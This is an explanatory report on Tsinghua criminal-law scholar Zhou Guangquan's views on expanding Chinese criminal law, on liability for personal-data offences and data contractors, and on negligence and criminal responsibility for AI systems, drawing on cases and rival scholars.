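# Zhou Guangquan on criminal law, data crimes and AI legislation in China

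## Who is Zhou Guangquan, and when does Zhou think new technology calls for new crimes?

Zhou Guangquan (周光权) is a criminal law scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and holds office in the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. Since 2016 Zhou has argued that the legislature should create new crimes, most of them minor, when social change produces real harms that the Criminal Law does not yet cover. Zhou calls this the active view of criminal legislation (积极刑法立法观), and counts the use of information networks among the fields where the law still lacks suitable minor offences.

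Zhou studied law at Renmin University of China and was dean of Tsinghua's law school from July 2022 to June 2025, according to *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020), a staff profile that the school has since updated. Zhou remains a professor, but a 2025 press report that called Zhou the dean is out of date. The same report named Zhou as a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews draft laws before the legislature votes on them. Zhou probably still holds that post, since the current congress sits until early 2028.

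Zhou's case for new crimes comes from academic writing, not from the committee. *法典化时代的刑法典修订* ("Revising the Criminal Code in an age of codification"; Zhou, 2021) makes the case most fully, and Zhou signed it only as a Tsinghua professor. Like much of Chinese criminal-law theory today, it draws heavily on German and Japanese authors. In *过渡型刑法学的主要贡献与发展前景* (Zhou, 2018), an essay on the state of the discipline, Zhou described Chinese criminal-law theory as "transitional", meaning that it was leaving behind a Soviet model of crime and that rival schools would have to coexist for a long time.

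### How China amends its criminal law

China's first Criminal Law dates from 1979. Over the next 18 years, the NPC's Standing Committee passed more than 20 decisions and supplementary rules on particular crimes, and lawmakers wrote clauses on criminal liability into 107 civil, administrative and economic statutes. A full revision in 1997 gathered this material into a single code. Since then the Standing Committee has changed criminal law almost entirely through numbered amendments, which insert, rewrite or delete individual articles.

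Zhou counted 505 articles and 483 offences in Chinese criminal law at the end of 2020. The 1997 code had 452 articles, eleven amendments had added 53 and removed one, and a separate 1998 decision on foreign-exchange fraud supplies one more. The amendments had also reworded 138 articles, and by Zhou's estimate nearly 40 percent of the code had changed. The eleventh amendment contained 13 articles on new crimes and 34 that revised old ones, according to Zhang Xiaoning's Japanese-language survey of recent Chinese criminal legislation, *中国の刑事立法に関する最新の動向*. The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on December 26, 2020, and it took effect on March 1, 2021. A twelfth amendment followed in December 2023, after Zhou's count.

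Two ideas are central to the debate over whether this growth is healthy. A legal interest (法益) is what a criminal prohibition is meant to protect, such as life, property or control of one's data. A prohibition is unjustified if nobody can name the interest it protects. The restraint of criminal law (刑法谦抑性) is the principle that punishment should be used only where civil and administrative law are not enough. Zhou compares this to a doctor not performing dangerous surgery on a patient whom medicine alone would cure, an analogy borrowed from the Japanese scholar Ida Makoto.

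### The active view

Zhou named the position in *积极刑法立法观在中国的确立* ("The establishment of the active view of criminal legislation in China"), an article in the journal 法学研究. The Peking University scholar Liang Genlin cites it as the fourth issue of 2016 in *刑法修正* ("Amending the criminal law"), which appeared in the journal's first issue of 2017. Zhou's later footnote dating the article to 2017 must therefore be a slip. According to Liang's summary, Zhou held that governing a modern society requires active legislation, that the law must sometimes step in before damage occurs, and that restraint is compatible with a necessary number of new crimes.

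By 2021 Zhou was making a more pointed argument, that a new minor offence can protect defendants because it takes away the courts' excuse for using a serious one. Zhou rejects the assumption, common among opponents of new crimes, that conduct outside the code goes unpunished in China. Courts there face public pressure to respond to conduct that people find intolerable, and Zhou says bluntly that their capacity to judge independently is weak. If the code has no minor offence of throwing objects from a height, Zhou argues, a court will very likely stretch the grave offence of endangering public safety by dangerous means to cover it, and the defendant will receive a heavier sentence than the opponents of new crimes had in mind.

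Zhou's appeal to foreign practice is a weaker argument. Zhou points out that Germany has widened its criminal law for some 50 years, and that Japan in 2017 made it a crime for organised groups to plan certain serious offences, punishable by up to five years in prison. These examples show that Zhou's position is not eccentric, but not that the expansion was wise, and plenty of German, Japanese and American scholars think it was unwise.

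Zhou also answers an objection specific to China, that it should need fewer minor crimes than other countries because its police can penalise minor misconduct under an administrative statute, without a criminal conviction. Zhou replies that every legal system has many minor crimes somewhere in its law, and that each recent Chinese addition corresponds to a recognisable type of harm. Where an offence such as dangerous driving seems to be applied too widely, Zhou blames courts and prosecutors, not the legislature. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Zhou's case. If courts are too weak to resist stretching serious offences, they are presumably also too weak to keep minor ones within bounds, and a legislature that knows this should take it into account.

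Zhou supports new offences without calling for harsher punishment. Zhou wants many of them to carry a maximum of one year in prison, some minor crimes to have lighter consequences after conviction, and the death penalty to be eventually limited to crimes in which someone has been killed.

### What a new crime must satisfy

Zhou sets conditions on the legislature's power to criminalise, most of them drawn from the idea of legal interest. The interest must be real, meaning that people can observe it and it is useful to them. Otherwise, a lawmaker could invent an interest to justify any prohibition. It must also be traceable to individuals. Crimes that endanger the public meet this condition because each person can feel the danger. Zhou finds the existing offence of group licentiousness, which covers group sex among consenting adults, doubtful because people's sexual conduct hardly affects anyone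 else's interests. Zhou would consider repealing some victimless crimes. Collective interests are acceptable only where most members of society can recognise them as their own, and the smooth running of an administrative agency does not qualify by itself.

The next condition is that lawmakers should investigate how serious a problem is and collect enough cases to demonstrate it. They should avoid criminalising conduct whose harm is still unclear. This may be the hardest condition to meet for a new technology, because cases accumulate only after people have been using it for some time.

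Zhou also rejects what Chinese scholars call "phenomenon legislation" (现象立法), the creation of a crime in response to a single event or sudden public scandal. Zhou thinks such laws clutter the code, and that lawmakers who pass them underestimate how much a careful reading of existing offences can achieve. Zhou is generally wary of public demands for severity. Social media can make people feel unsafe even when the conduct they fear has become no more common or harmful. In that situation, Zhou would have the authorities publish accurate facts without changing the law.

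Finally, all milder remedies must be inadequate. Zhou ties this condition to the constitution, which protects personal freedom and so obliges the legislature to use imprisonment sparingly.

Zhou's own proposals do not always visibly meet these strict conditions. In a single sentence, the same article recommends offences for noise pollution, sexual harassment, serious violations of workers' right to rest and the blocking of traffic, without data on how common or serious the conduct is. It also recommends a crime of failing to rescue a person in danger, which Zhou introduces as a way to promote "socialist core values". Zhou then gives a better justification, which is that human life is the most important legal interest and the duty would apply only where rescue carries no risk to the rescuer.

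### Cybercrime as the test case

Zhou believes the legislature has already met the standard for crimes committed through computers and networks. Ordinary life depends on computer systems, and the internet has exposed personal information, property and physical safety to new threats. Each of these interests belongs to identifiable people. Zhou concludes that the recent cybercrime provisions, like those on terrorism and the environment, address serious and widespread harms.

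The most important of these provisions date from the ninth amendment, in 2015. Liang explains that they apply the criminal law earlier and to more people. A company that provides network services can now commit a crime by refusing to carry out its security duties. Setting up a website or chat group for fraud is an offence even if no fraud follows. Supplying hosting, advertising or payment services to a customer the supplier knows is committing crimes online is an offence in its own right. Each offence carries a maximum of three years in prison, which fits Zhou's preference for a wide range of offences with light penalties.

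Zhou thinks one gap remains and proposes a new offence of obstructing business to fill it. People can cripple a business through its computer systems without breaking anything physical, and Chinese courts have mostly dealt with such cases under the offence of sabotaging production and business operations. That offence covers destroying machinery, maiming draught animals and "other methods". Under a standard rule of interpretation, a catch-all phrase covers only things similar to the items listed before it. Zhou therefore argues that the "other methods" must also damage tools or materials of production, for instance by cutting off power or ruining seedlings, and concludes that interference through software is not covered. Zhou calls convicting people for it under this offence a "soft interpretation" of the law, and thinks it threatens the principle that nobody may be punished for an act that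 the law had not defined as a crime.

The proposal does well on some of Zhou's conditions. The interest is real, it belongs to identifiable owners and workers, and the problem goes beyond any single incident. The 2021 article is weaker on evidence, since Zhou refers to a large number of cases but gives no figure. Zhou also does not explain there why damages or an administrative fine would not be enough.

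The same reasoning suggests that a new technology does not call for a new crime when an existing offence already describes the conduct. Two recent cases involving artificial intelligence illustrate this. In *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生 专家建议构建“行政前置刑法兜底”分层治理模式*, a report for the newspaper Legal Daily, Chen Lei (2026) describes a man in Hubei province who helped fraudsters imitate the voices of elderly people's grandsons and take 60,000 yuan from three victims. The court convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to two years and one month in prison. In Hunan province, a student turned still photographs into videos that passed a payment app's facial check, and took more than 50,000 yuan from other people's accounts. The court treated this as theft. Neither court needed a new offence, and the criminal-law scholars Chen interviewed saw no need at present for a major revision of the code.

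### One code or many statutes

Zhang Mingkai, also a professor at Tsinghua, supports the active view as Zhou does, and Zhou's list of missing offences draws on his work. But Zhang is Zhou's best-known opponent on where the new crimes should go. Zhou wants nearly all of them in the Criminal Code, while Zhang would also put crimes and their penalties in separate criminal statutes and in the administrative laws that regulate each field.

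According to Zhou, Zhang objects to a single criminal code on both practical and constitutional grounds. The administrative statute sets out what a company must not do, but the punishment is in the code, so officials struggle to coordinate administrative and criminal enforcement. The code also ends up full of "blank" provisions, which punish violations of state regulations without describing the conduct. In effect, these provisions let government agencies decide what is criminal, a power that the constitution reserves to the legislature.

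Zhou replies that administrative statutes would also divide the rule, since they usually list duties in one chapter and penalties in another. Coordination is hard because administrative violations and crimes overlap in complicated ways, wherever the text is placed. As for blank provisions, Zhou thinks some delegation is unavoidable and gives drugs as the example. Even if the Narcotics Control Law defined every drug offence in full, chemists would keep inventing new substances, and courts would still depend on a list that an agency updates. Zhang's model would therefore not end delegation, though it might reduce it, and Zhou concedes elsewhere in the article that the code has too many blank provisions.

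Zhou's positive reasons concern Chinese institutions more than legal logic. Zhou writes that officials still have a "dependence" on criminal punishment. If every administrative law could create crimes, each new law might add several, some of them only to strengthen an agency's authority. Penalties would also become inconsistent, because lawmakers draft statutes years apart and often raise the penalties at the last moment. Local judges, whose abilities vary widely, would have to search dozens of laws for the right provision. Zhou sees the years from 1979 to 1997 as proof that all this can happen.

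Zhou allows exceptions. The 1998 decision on foreign-exchange fraud stayed outside the code because the Asian financial crisis had set off a wave of such fraud, and a senior legislator expected that freer currency rules might one day make the offence unnecessary. A separate statute would be easier to repeal. The same reasoning could apply to a technology whose dangers may prove temporary, though Zhou does not draw that conclusion.

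Several other scholars side with Zhang, at least in part, so Zhou is defending existing practice against a good deal of academic opinion. Liang would keep the code for stable, serious crimes and move regulatory offences, which change quickly, into administrative statutes. As an example, Liang cites the crime of infringing citizens' personal information, which the legislature broadened before China had a proper data-protection statute to define what it covered. In *刑法法源与刑事立法模式*, a study of the sources of criminal law, Lu Jianping would keep the code dominant and revive the other kinds of statute as supplements. In *法典化时代的刑事立法理念、模式选择与发展方向*, Chen Hongbing (2024) accepts the active view but wants several kinds of statute, so that the code can stay stable while the law keeps up with society. Chen also doubts that the legislature will give up the single code any time soon.

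### Two criticisms of the active view

Zhou asserts in the title of his 2016 article that the active view has become established in China. Liang denies that the run of amendments means this, but defends the expansion of criminal law itself. In 2013 the legislature abolished re-education through labour, a system in which police-led committees could detain people without trial, and some of the conduct it had covered needed to be brought under other laws. Liang also considers Western scholars' warnings about overcriminalisation misplaced in China, whose code contained 468 offences after the ninth amendment, most of them with high thresholds.

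Liang worries about the quality of the drafting and the lack of control over it. The ninth amendment made it a crime to use "extremism" to undermine the state's systems of marriage, justice, education or social management, but did not define extremism. Liang thinks such an offence could reach almost any part of local government. Zhou's conditions would also count against it, because they require lawmakers to define new offences precisely. But those conditions are advice, and the legislature can ignore them without consequence because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for failing to protect a genuine legal interest. Liang looks for firmer limits in the constitution and in narrow interpretation by the courts.

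Wei Changdong, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, is more hostile in *刑法立法“反向运动”中的象征主义倾向及其规避*, an article on "symbolism" in criminal legislation. Wei argues that the legislature has been amending the code to satisfy public demands, whether voiced or only presumed by lawmakers, in order to shore up confidence in the state's ability to govern. Wei thinks the resulting law goes unused and is less effective. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *以科学立法促进刑法话语体系发展*, similarly argues that Chinese criminal legislation moved from a crude phase to a symbolic one and has yet to become scientific.

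Zhou flatly denies that the laws on cybercrime, terrorism and the environment are symbolic. Zhou and Wei largely agree in principle, since Zhou also condemns laws that exist only to reassure people. They disagree over the facts, and Zhou's article offers little evidence. It names the harms but gives no figures for victims or prosecutions. Such figures could show that an offence has a practical use, although they could not show why the legislature passed it. Zhou's argument about the courts is harder for Wei to rebut, because even an offence that lawmakers created for show may spare a defendant a conviction for a much more serious crime.

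## When does handling personal data or serving other firms online become a crime?

Handling personal data becomes a crime in China when someone obtains, sells or provides it in breach of state rules and the circumstances are serious. Zhou thinks courts should convict firms that take people's data without consent, but should be slow to convict a contractor that processed the data for such a firm in good faith. Zhou (2021) makes this argument in *委托处理个人信息与侵犯公民个人信息罪* ("Entrusted processing of personal information and the crime of infringing citizens' personal information"), a Global Law Review (环球法律评论) article on entrusted processing, where one firm processes personal data on another's instructions. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law the same year. Zhou again signed the article only as a Tsinghua professor.

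Zhou supports creating new minor offences, but this article concerns an existing offence and mostly argues for limiting it. Zhou presents those limits as an application of the principle that criminal law should be used with restraint.

### What Article 253-1 covers

The legislature added Article 253-1 to the Criminal Law in 2009 and aimed it mainly at staff of state organs and of sectors such as finance, telecoms and medicine. In 2015 the ninth amendment extended it to any person or company. It is a crime to sell, provide or illegally obtain citizens' personal information in breach of "relevant state regulations" if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the circumstances are especially serious.

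A judicial interpretation, which is binding guidance from China's highest court and prosecution office, has defined these terms since June 2017. Personal information is anything that identifies a particular person or reflects that person's activities, alone or combined with other information. Buying data can count as illegally obtaining it, and posting it online counts as providing it. Even a firm that collected data lawfully needs consent to pass it on, unless it has processed the data so that nobody can identify the person or reverse the processing.

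Whether the circumstances are serious depends largely on how many items of data are involved, and of what kind:

| Kind of data | Serious | Serious, if the seller or provider got the data through its own work or services | Especially serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking, content of communications, credit, property | 50 items | 25 items | 500 items |
| Accommodation, communication records, health, transactions | 500 items | 250 items | 5,000 items |
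| Other personal information | 5,000 items | 2,500 items | 50,000 items |

Other facts can lead to the same result, such as illegal income of 5,000 yuan, or supplying data to someone the supplier knows or should know is using it for crime. The official commentary on the interpretation, *最高法、最高检官方解读《侵犯公民个人信息犯罪司法解释》* (2017), says the halved thresholds are for insiders who leak data. But the wording also covers data obtained "while providing services", which is how most data contractors obtain it.

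According to the commentary's figures, courts accepted about 12 new cases a month under the 2009 text and about 35 a month in the 14 months after the 2015 amendment.

Feng Wenjie (2025), in *侵犯公民个人信息罪中“为合法经营”情形的认定*, examined the concession to business in the 2017 interpretation, which was still in force at the time. A firm that illegally buys or receives ordinary personal data for a lawful business commits the crime only if it makes more than 50,000 yuan from the data, has recently been punished for the same thing, or does something comparably serious. The concession does not cover sensitive data, and it ends once the firm sells the data or passes it on illegally. Feng would extend it to sensitive data that the buyer does not intend to resell, and complains that courts sometimes ignore it. In one case, the court accepted that a defendant had acquired more than 50,000 ordinary items for a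 lawful business, but still applied the harsher general rule.

### Whose interest does the offence protect?

Zhou holds that Article 253-1 protects each person's control over their own information (个人信息自决权). His reasons are mostly textual. The offence is in the chapter on crimes against personal and democratic rights, not the chapter on public order, and the provisions next to it protect private correspondence. The 2017 interpretation also makes consent decisive when a firm passes on data it collected lawfully.

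Other scholars think the offence protects a public interest. Qu Xinjiu, whom Zhou cites, argues that personal information bears on the public good, national security and even a country's sovereignty over information. Ma Yongqiang (2021), in *侵犯公民个人信息罪的法益属性确证*, gives the fullest reply from Zhou's side of the debate. Ma argues that a collective interest must be like clean air, which everyone can use, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which nobody can divide into shares. In Ma's view, personal information meets none of these conditions. Ma also warns that collective interests are vague, and so give the state an easy excuse to punish more.

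The dispute matters most where people have consented. Zhou thinks there is no crime if they agreed, even if the firm broke some other rule. His view is awkward when people sell their own identities. Ma describes brokers who seek out migrant workers and old people willing to sell their identity details and have them sign a "transfer authorisation". The brokers then open online shops in the sellers' names and sell the accounts to counterfeiters and fraudsters. In a case from Guangdong province, the accounts belonged to more than a thousand people, all of whom had consented.

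Ma wants to convict the brokers and argues that consent to give away one's identity is invalid because individuals owe some respect to public values. This argument brings back much of the public interest that Ma had just excluded. Zhou's article does not address the problem, and under its simpler account of consent the brokers would seem not to be guilty, at least of this offence.

### The lender, the data firm and the data source

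Zhou's main example has three firms. A is an online lender, B is a data company, and C is a supplier with a large database. When someone applies for a loan, A sends the applicant's details to B and asks about the risk of fraud. B passes the query to C under a separate contract. C's algorithm returns a fraud score, and B relays it to A. Few small lenders can afford to build such a system themselves, and Zhou thinks that without this service some would have to lend less or close.

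Zhou sets C aside because most suppliers like C are qualified and operate lawfully. The difficult question is when A and B commit a crime.

A decides why and how to process the data, so A must have obtained it properly. If A bought the data illegally or evaded the consent rule, handing it to B continues that wrongdoing. Zhou illustrates this with a case from Zhenjiang, in Jiangsu province. The defendants ran several loan apps, including Seven-Day Loan (七天贷), which made borrowers name emergency contacts and upload their address books. They then gave a debt-collection company the details of more than 520,000 borrowers and more than 1.57 million emergency contacts.

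Lenders in such cases usually argue that the borrower consented. Zhou replies that borrowers can consent only for themselves, and that each emergency contact had to agree separately. Zhou bases this on the 2021 statute, which came after the court's 2020 ruling. The argument probably still holds, because the Cybersecurity Law already required firms to get consent from the people whose data they collected.

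The collection company looked like an outside contractor but belonged to the same criminal organisation as the lender. Zhou would therefore treat the two as one and reject any claim that the collector did not know where the data came from. In a Lanzhou case, the collectors worked for other companies, and the lender gave them accounts on its internal platform, where they could see borrowers' bank cards, call records and phone contacts. Zhou considers them accomplices too, because they knew many of the people listed had never agreed.

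A can also break the law through the data it gets back from B. Some debt collectors pay for "lost-contact repair", or new phone numbers for borrowers who have disappeared. A court in Shandong province convicted six people over a chain of sales involving more than 150,000 such records. Zhou says the answer in this case should depend on what the contract said and where the numbers came from, though the public would instinctively find it easy. In practice, Zhou adds, the supplier has usually scraped or stolen the numbers, which makes both sides guilty. Some lenders have also abused their connection to a contractor's system by repeatedly querying it for facial data on borrowers' relatives, whom they then followed and harassed.

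### When is the contractor guilty?

A contractor is plainly guilty if it keeps a client's data and sells it. Zhou thinks it is also likely to be guilty if it takes data from an obviously dubious source without a written contract or any checks, or if the client produces consent forms for far fewer people than it sends data on. Nor may a contractor illegally gather extra data to finish the job, as some did by forging moving images of people's faces to get past identity checks. A contractor that keeps data after the contract ends only to settle its accounts with the client breaches the Personal Information Protection Law but commits no crime.

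Outside such situations, Zhou offers B four possible defences. The most important is that B had good reason to trust A's source. B never meets the borrowers, so its duty to check is lighter than A's. It must check the form of the authorisations A supplies, but need not investigate whether each one is genuine. Zhou also puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, so without evidence that A lacked consent, there is no factual basis for convicting B.

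B may also be able to show that it broke no state regulation. Most data processing requires only an ordinary internet information licence, whereas personal credit reporting needs special permission. Zhou argues that almost no entrusted processing amounts to credit reporting, because a credit bureau collects information and supplies it to many lenders, while B checks what one client already has and reports only to that client. The distinction is less clear than Zhou suggests, because the fraud score the lender pays for is new information to the lender.

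A clear contract is a further defence. If A has promised that its data is genuine and lawfully obtained, and has shown B proof of consent, Zhou would normally treat B's duty as fulfilled. B's position is stronger if every query carries a unique code traceable to a signed authorisation, or if B does spot checks. These measures should count for more than the promise, because a dishonest lender would be willing to make a false one and a contractor that wants the business has little incentive to question it. Zhou partly addresses this problem by requiring B to cut off a client whose queries become abnormal, since a contractor that lets the abuse continue may become an accomplice.

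### What counts as location tracking?

Zhou's last defence is that B took reasonable safeguards. It matters most for location data, where 50 items can be enough for a crime.

Suppose A gives B the names and phone numbers of some borrowers and asks whether the borrowers spend their time near the addresses they gave. B's system looks at the past six months and returns a score for how far each address is from the person's usual area, but no coordinates. A then breaks the contract, queries the system repeatedly, combines the answers with other data and works out where particular people are. If prosecutors count each query as an item of location tracking that B supplied, B will pass the threshold almost at once.

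Zhou would blame only A. Zhou reads "location tracking" to mean information as direct and precise as a GPS position or a vehicle's recorded route. A needed so many queries and other sources that probably no single answer revealed where anyone was. The official commentary gives some support for this strict reading, since under it courts should not add other kinds of data to the 50-item group.

Zhou also argues that B's scores are not personal information, because nobody could identify a person from them without additional information. This is much harder to accept. The exception in the 2017 interpretation applies only if nobody can reverse the processing, and A already knows whose score it is receiving. Feng discusses a case in which investigators followed a person whose identity they knew, and the court treated the record of that person's movements as personal information. Feng points out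 that the interpretation also covers information that identifies someone only in combination with other facts. B's scores might therefore fall under one of the higher thresholds even if they are not location tracking. B would then have to rely on its safeguards and lack of criminal intent, which are better arguments.

### Neutral business conduct and the problem of knowledge

These defences rest on the idea of neutral business conduct, an ordinary commercial service that a customer happens to use for a crime. Zhou imagines a predatory lender that sends B a mass of data, some of it with real consent and some with forged authorisations. B cannot check every authorisation. Zhou would not convict B of helping the lender unless something was clearly abnormal or other evidence showed that B knew. Zhou had already discussed neutral business and the limits of accomplice liability in a 2019 article,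 cited here, which starts from the case of Lin Xiaoqing, who was accused of fraud and extortion.

The problem extends beyond technology firms to lawyers. Caixin's *To Advise or Not to Advise* (2024) uses the case of Feng Bo, a lawyer whose client was a loan shark, to illustrate the dilemma many Chinese lawyers face in choosing whom to represent.

Even if prosecutors cannot prove that an online provider was an accomplice, they can charge it with assisting information-network crime, the ninth amendment's offence of knowingly serving online criminals. Much depends on the meaning of "knowingly". In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, Deng Jinting studied published first-instance judgments and found that courts had no clear standard for it.

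Zhou reports two competing approaches. Zhang Mingkai would decide whether the circumstances are serious enough by weighing the interests at stake, how the law should divide the risk between the parties, and what one could fairly expect of the provider. Liu Xianquan proposes a majority rule, under which courts may presume that a platform knew if, according to its own records, more than half of its customers use it for crime. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't help courts judge a large provider with thousands of criminal customers among millions of honest ones. Zhou adopts neither. For data contractors, Zhou looks instead at the particular client, what checks B made and whether there were warning signs.

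Some scholars doubt that neutrality should matter. Wang Huawei (2020), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Neutral Help Behavior*, argues that the term only describes help given in the course of a job and cannot by itself justify an acquittal. Wang would consider whether the helper created a risk, how close the help was to the crime in time and place, what the industry's norms were, and whether one could fairly expect the helper to refuse. Yao Wanqin (2017), in *Neutral Help Behavior and Objective Imputation Theory*, would punish help only if it created a danger the law does not permit and that danger then became real. Zhou's argument for B would largely hold under both tests, because it relies on what B checked and could have known, and very little on the word "neutral".

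Jing Lijia (2025), in *On the Normative Attribute of the Offence of Aiding Cyber-related Criminal Activities*, describes a surge in cases and widespread concern that the assisting offence has become a "pocket" crime, into which prosecutors can put almost anything. Some scholars now want to abolish it. The surge complicates Zhou's argument that new minor offences protect defendants from heavier charges. Without the offence, some of these defendants might have been convicted as accomplices to fraud, but others might not have been charged at all, and the surge alone does not show which group is larger.

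### Platforms

The platform case that Chinese scholars discuss most is that of Kuaibo (快播), a video-sharing service also known as Qvod. A court convicted it in 2016 of disseminating pornographic material for profit, and *Boundary of Criminal Responsibility of Internet Service Providers* (Chen Xuan, 2018) describes the heated debate that followed. Gao Lei, in *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, would judge such a service by the proportion of its use that is unlawful, whether it encouraged that use, and how much that use would cost to prevent. Gao accepts that a service may have to be held responsible for the acts of users whom nobody can identify, but wants its punishment to be more limited than theirs.

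*The Boundary of Criminal Liability of Internet Service Providers* (Chen Hongbing, 2019) is more protective of platforms. Chen argues that they must remove material after notice but have no general duty to monitor what users upload, and that criminal liability should be exceptional. Chen would limit the assisting offence to platforms that provide technical support meant specifically for crime or are deeply involved in it.

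Zhou's discussion of data contractors supports a similar conclusion. Zhou stresses that B, the contractor, is not a regulator and has neither the authority nor the means to supervise its clients, but must act when it notices abuse. By the same reasoning, platforms would not have to search for crime but could not ignore it once they noticed it. This is an inference, since the article does not deal with user content.

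The ninth amendment's offence of refusing to carry out security duties applies to a platform only if it defies a regulator's order to correct a failure, and a serious leak of user data or another listed harm follows. Prosecutors seldom use it. Cheng Yiqiao (2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, notes that scholars call it a "zombie clause", and blames its disuse on its heavy dependence on administrative rules written for other purposes. Cheng wants the law to define the sources of a platform's duties more clearly, and to hold platforms responsible above all for risks that their own algorithms and rules create or greatly increase. The neglect of this offence is a pity, because the regulator's order gives providers fair warning before they can be charged, and the assisting offence requires no such order.

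### Too little enforcement and too much

Zhou concludes that enforcement against data crime is still far too weak. The criminal law gives personal information only a "low level" of protection, because individual victims rarely report offences, it is hard to collect evidence of how serious the offences are, and organised groups are hard to investigate. Zhou also insists that prosecutors must not overreach and that courts should be extremely cautious about convicting a contractor even when its client is guilty.

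These positions are compatible, since the thieves who escape and the contractors who face doubtful charges are mostly different people. But Zhou offers no figures for either problem, and judges enforcement to be weak by how safe citizens feel, which Zhou elsewhere warns lawmakers not to rely on. Feng, writing four years later, worries more about excess and thinks prosecutions for infringing personal information are spreading too widely because China's other protections for such data are incomplete.

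The rules may soon become stricter for service providers. On January 31, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published a 68-article draft law on preventing and controlling cybercrime. The draft (2026) puts the police in charge and sets duties for telecom, financial and internet companies, while promising to protect their lawful interests. It would also apply to foreign organisations that serve users in China. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance*, called its provisions sweeping and a serious threat to human rights. If the legislature enacts the draft, contractors like B may find Zhou's defences harder to use, because added legal duties make it harder for a firm to show that it broke no regulation and had no reason to be suspicious.

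## Who is criminally responsible when AI is misused or causes an accident?

Under current Chinese law only people and organisations can commit crimes, so when someone misuses an AI system, or the system causes an accident, prosecutors must look to those who designed, made or used it. Zhou would hold designers and makers guilty of negligence if they could have avoided the harm but failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Zhou proposed this in July 2026 in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (Zhou, 2026), an article on negligence in the age of AI for the law journal 法学家. The article, which Zhou again signed only as a Tsinghua professor, deals with accidents. For deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, Chinese courts have so far relied on existing offences.

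### Could an AI system be a criminal?

Liu Xianquan, of East China University of Political Science and Law, thinks a future AI system could be criminally responsible. In a 2018 article, Liu and Hu Hejia argued that a robot should bear criminal responsibility once it has acquired consciousness and a will through deep learning and does serious harm outside its programming. *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (Liu Xianquan, 2021), a Japanese translation of an article on how criminal responsibility changes with technology, traces a history from ordinary robots such as cash machines, through today's "weak" AI, which can learn but has no will of its own, to a "strong" AI that would decide for itself. Liu regards free decision as the core of criminal responsibility, so responsibility should pass from the human to the machine once the machine can decide freely. Liu accepts that strong AI does not exist yet and treats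 every present system as a tool.

Ye Liangfang (2019), of Zhejiang University, argues in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?") that AI can never be criminally responsible. Ye criticizes most opponents of the idea for saying only that AI is not advanced enough, which concedes that future AI could be responsible. Ye instead bases the argument on cognition, will and feeling.

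The argument from cognition is weaker now that general-purpose models work competently in many fields. Ye wrote that AI succeeded only in single narrow fields, such as go, and saw almost no prospect of its matching human thought across fields. On will, Ye points out that a driverless car does not move until someone starts it and that people can always cut the power. This is not enough to show that AI lacks a will, since a prisoner still has a will when guards lock him up.

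Ye's argument that AI has no feelings is better. Punishment deters people because they fear suffering, but a machine that feels nothing cannot fear the penalties some scholars have proposed, such as deleting its data or destroying it. Ye compares punishing robots to historical animal trials, including one in 1522 in which a church court in Autun, France, tried rats for eating barley. Companies have no feelings either, but Ye argues that punishing them differs because people make their decisions and a fine hurts shareholders, who then have a reason to run the company better. Punishing an AI system for a "crime" it committed independently would not influence anyone in this way. The authorities might still want to alter or destroy a dangerous system, but they would not need a criminal conviction to do so.

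Liu Yanhong, the critic of symbolic legislation, has called the debate a false problem. This criticism is partly fair, because Ye and Liu Xianquan agree about every system that exists today.

More recently, Wu Yisen (2025) takes a middle position in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*. Wu would let the law recognise some AI systems as acting subjects without making them criminally responsible. To qualify, a system would need autonomous awareness when it acted, and its conduct would have to be socially equivalent to a person's. Courts could then apply the rules for crimes with several participants, such as those on a participant who goes beyond the common plan, but only the humans would be punished.

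Zhou does not say in the abstract of the 2026 article whether an AI system could be an offender. Zhou writes that AI cannot be applied without people, and that the problem for negligence theory is a "human-machine hybrid". This suggests that Zhou would always look for the responsible humans, a position close to Ye's on present systems. But this is an inference, and it leaves open how Zhou would view a machine with a will of its own.

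### Zhou's theory of negligence

Negligence means unintentionally causing harm through lack of care. Yang Xufeng's *过失犯的结果回避可能性* (2023) describes two schools of thought. The older one focuses on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The newer one holds that a person who could have foreseen the harm is still not negligent if they took the steps required to avoid it. Zhou wants to end this dispute by making avoidability the central question, with foresight as a precondition of the duty to avoid harm. His position is close in substance to the newer school.

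Zhou has worked on avoidability for two decades. *结果假定发生与过失犯* (Zhou, 2005) discusses a surgeon who leaves his post to take a long-distance call, which delays a cancer patient's operation, and the patient loses a chance of survival. The patient might have died even if the operation had been on time. Zhou concluded that the court should acquit if it is uncertain whether proper care would have prevented the harm and the breach did not clearly increase the danger. Yang Xufeng adds that a court should take the perspective before the event to establish whether a precaution was necessary and possible, and use hindsight to establish whether it would have worked.

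This approach has a practical advantage for AI because engineers can often test whether a different design would have prevented a mistake, even if the system's maker cannot explain why it happened.

Zhou requires foresight of a "low-level danger", which is less certain than a specific forecast and hard to define. This requirement lies between two familiar standards. One requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm fairly specifically. It would let most makers of AI systems off, because the systems often behave in ways that their makers cannot predict in detail. The other requires only a vague sense of unease, which almost anyone who releases a new technology has. Zhou believes the intermediate standard would prevent serious accidents without discouraging innovation.

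The abstract gives no test for distinguishing a low-level danger from mere unease. Perhaps the maker must have had an identifiable reason for concern, such as a poor test result or a report of a similar failure. That would explain why Zhou also imposes a duty to gather information, since without it a maker could escape liability by not looking for problems.

Program designers and product makers must use that information to prepare reasonable and systematic safeguards in advance. Zhou calls this the duty to plan for the removal of risk (风险排除预设义务) and regards it as the distinctive feature of negligence in an information society. A software designer's mistake may come months before an accident, whereas a careless driver usually makes one seconds before a crash. Zhou judges the safeguards by the technology of the time, so makers are not negligent for lacking a safeguard that was invented later.

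Zhou then applies the principle that criminal law should be used with restraint through two doctrines that limit punishment. Under the doctrine of permitted risk, the law tolerates a danger because the activity is useful and those involved have taken proper care. The principle of trust allows people to rely on others to act properly unless there are signs that they will not.

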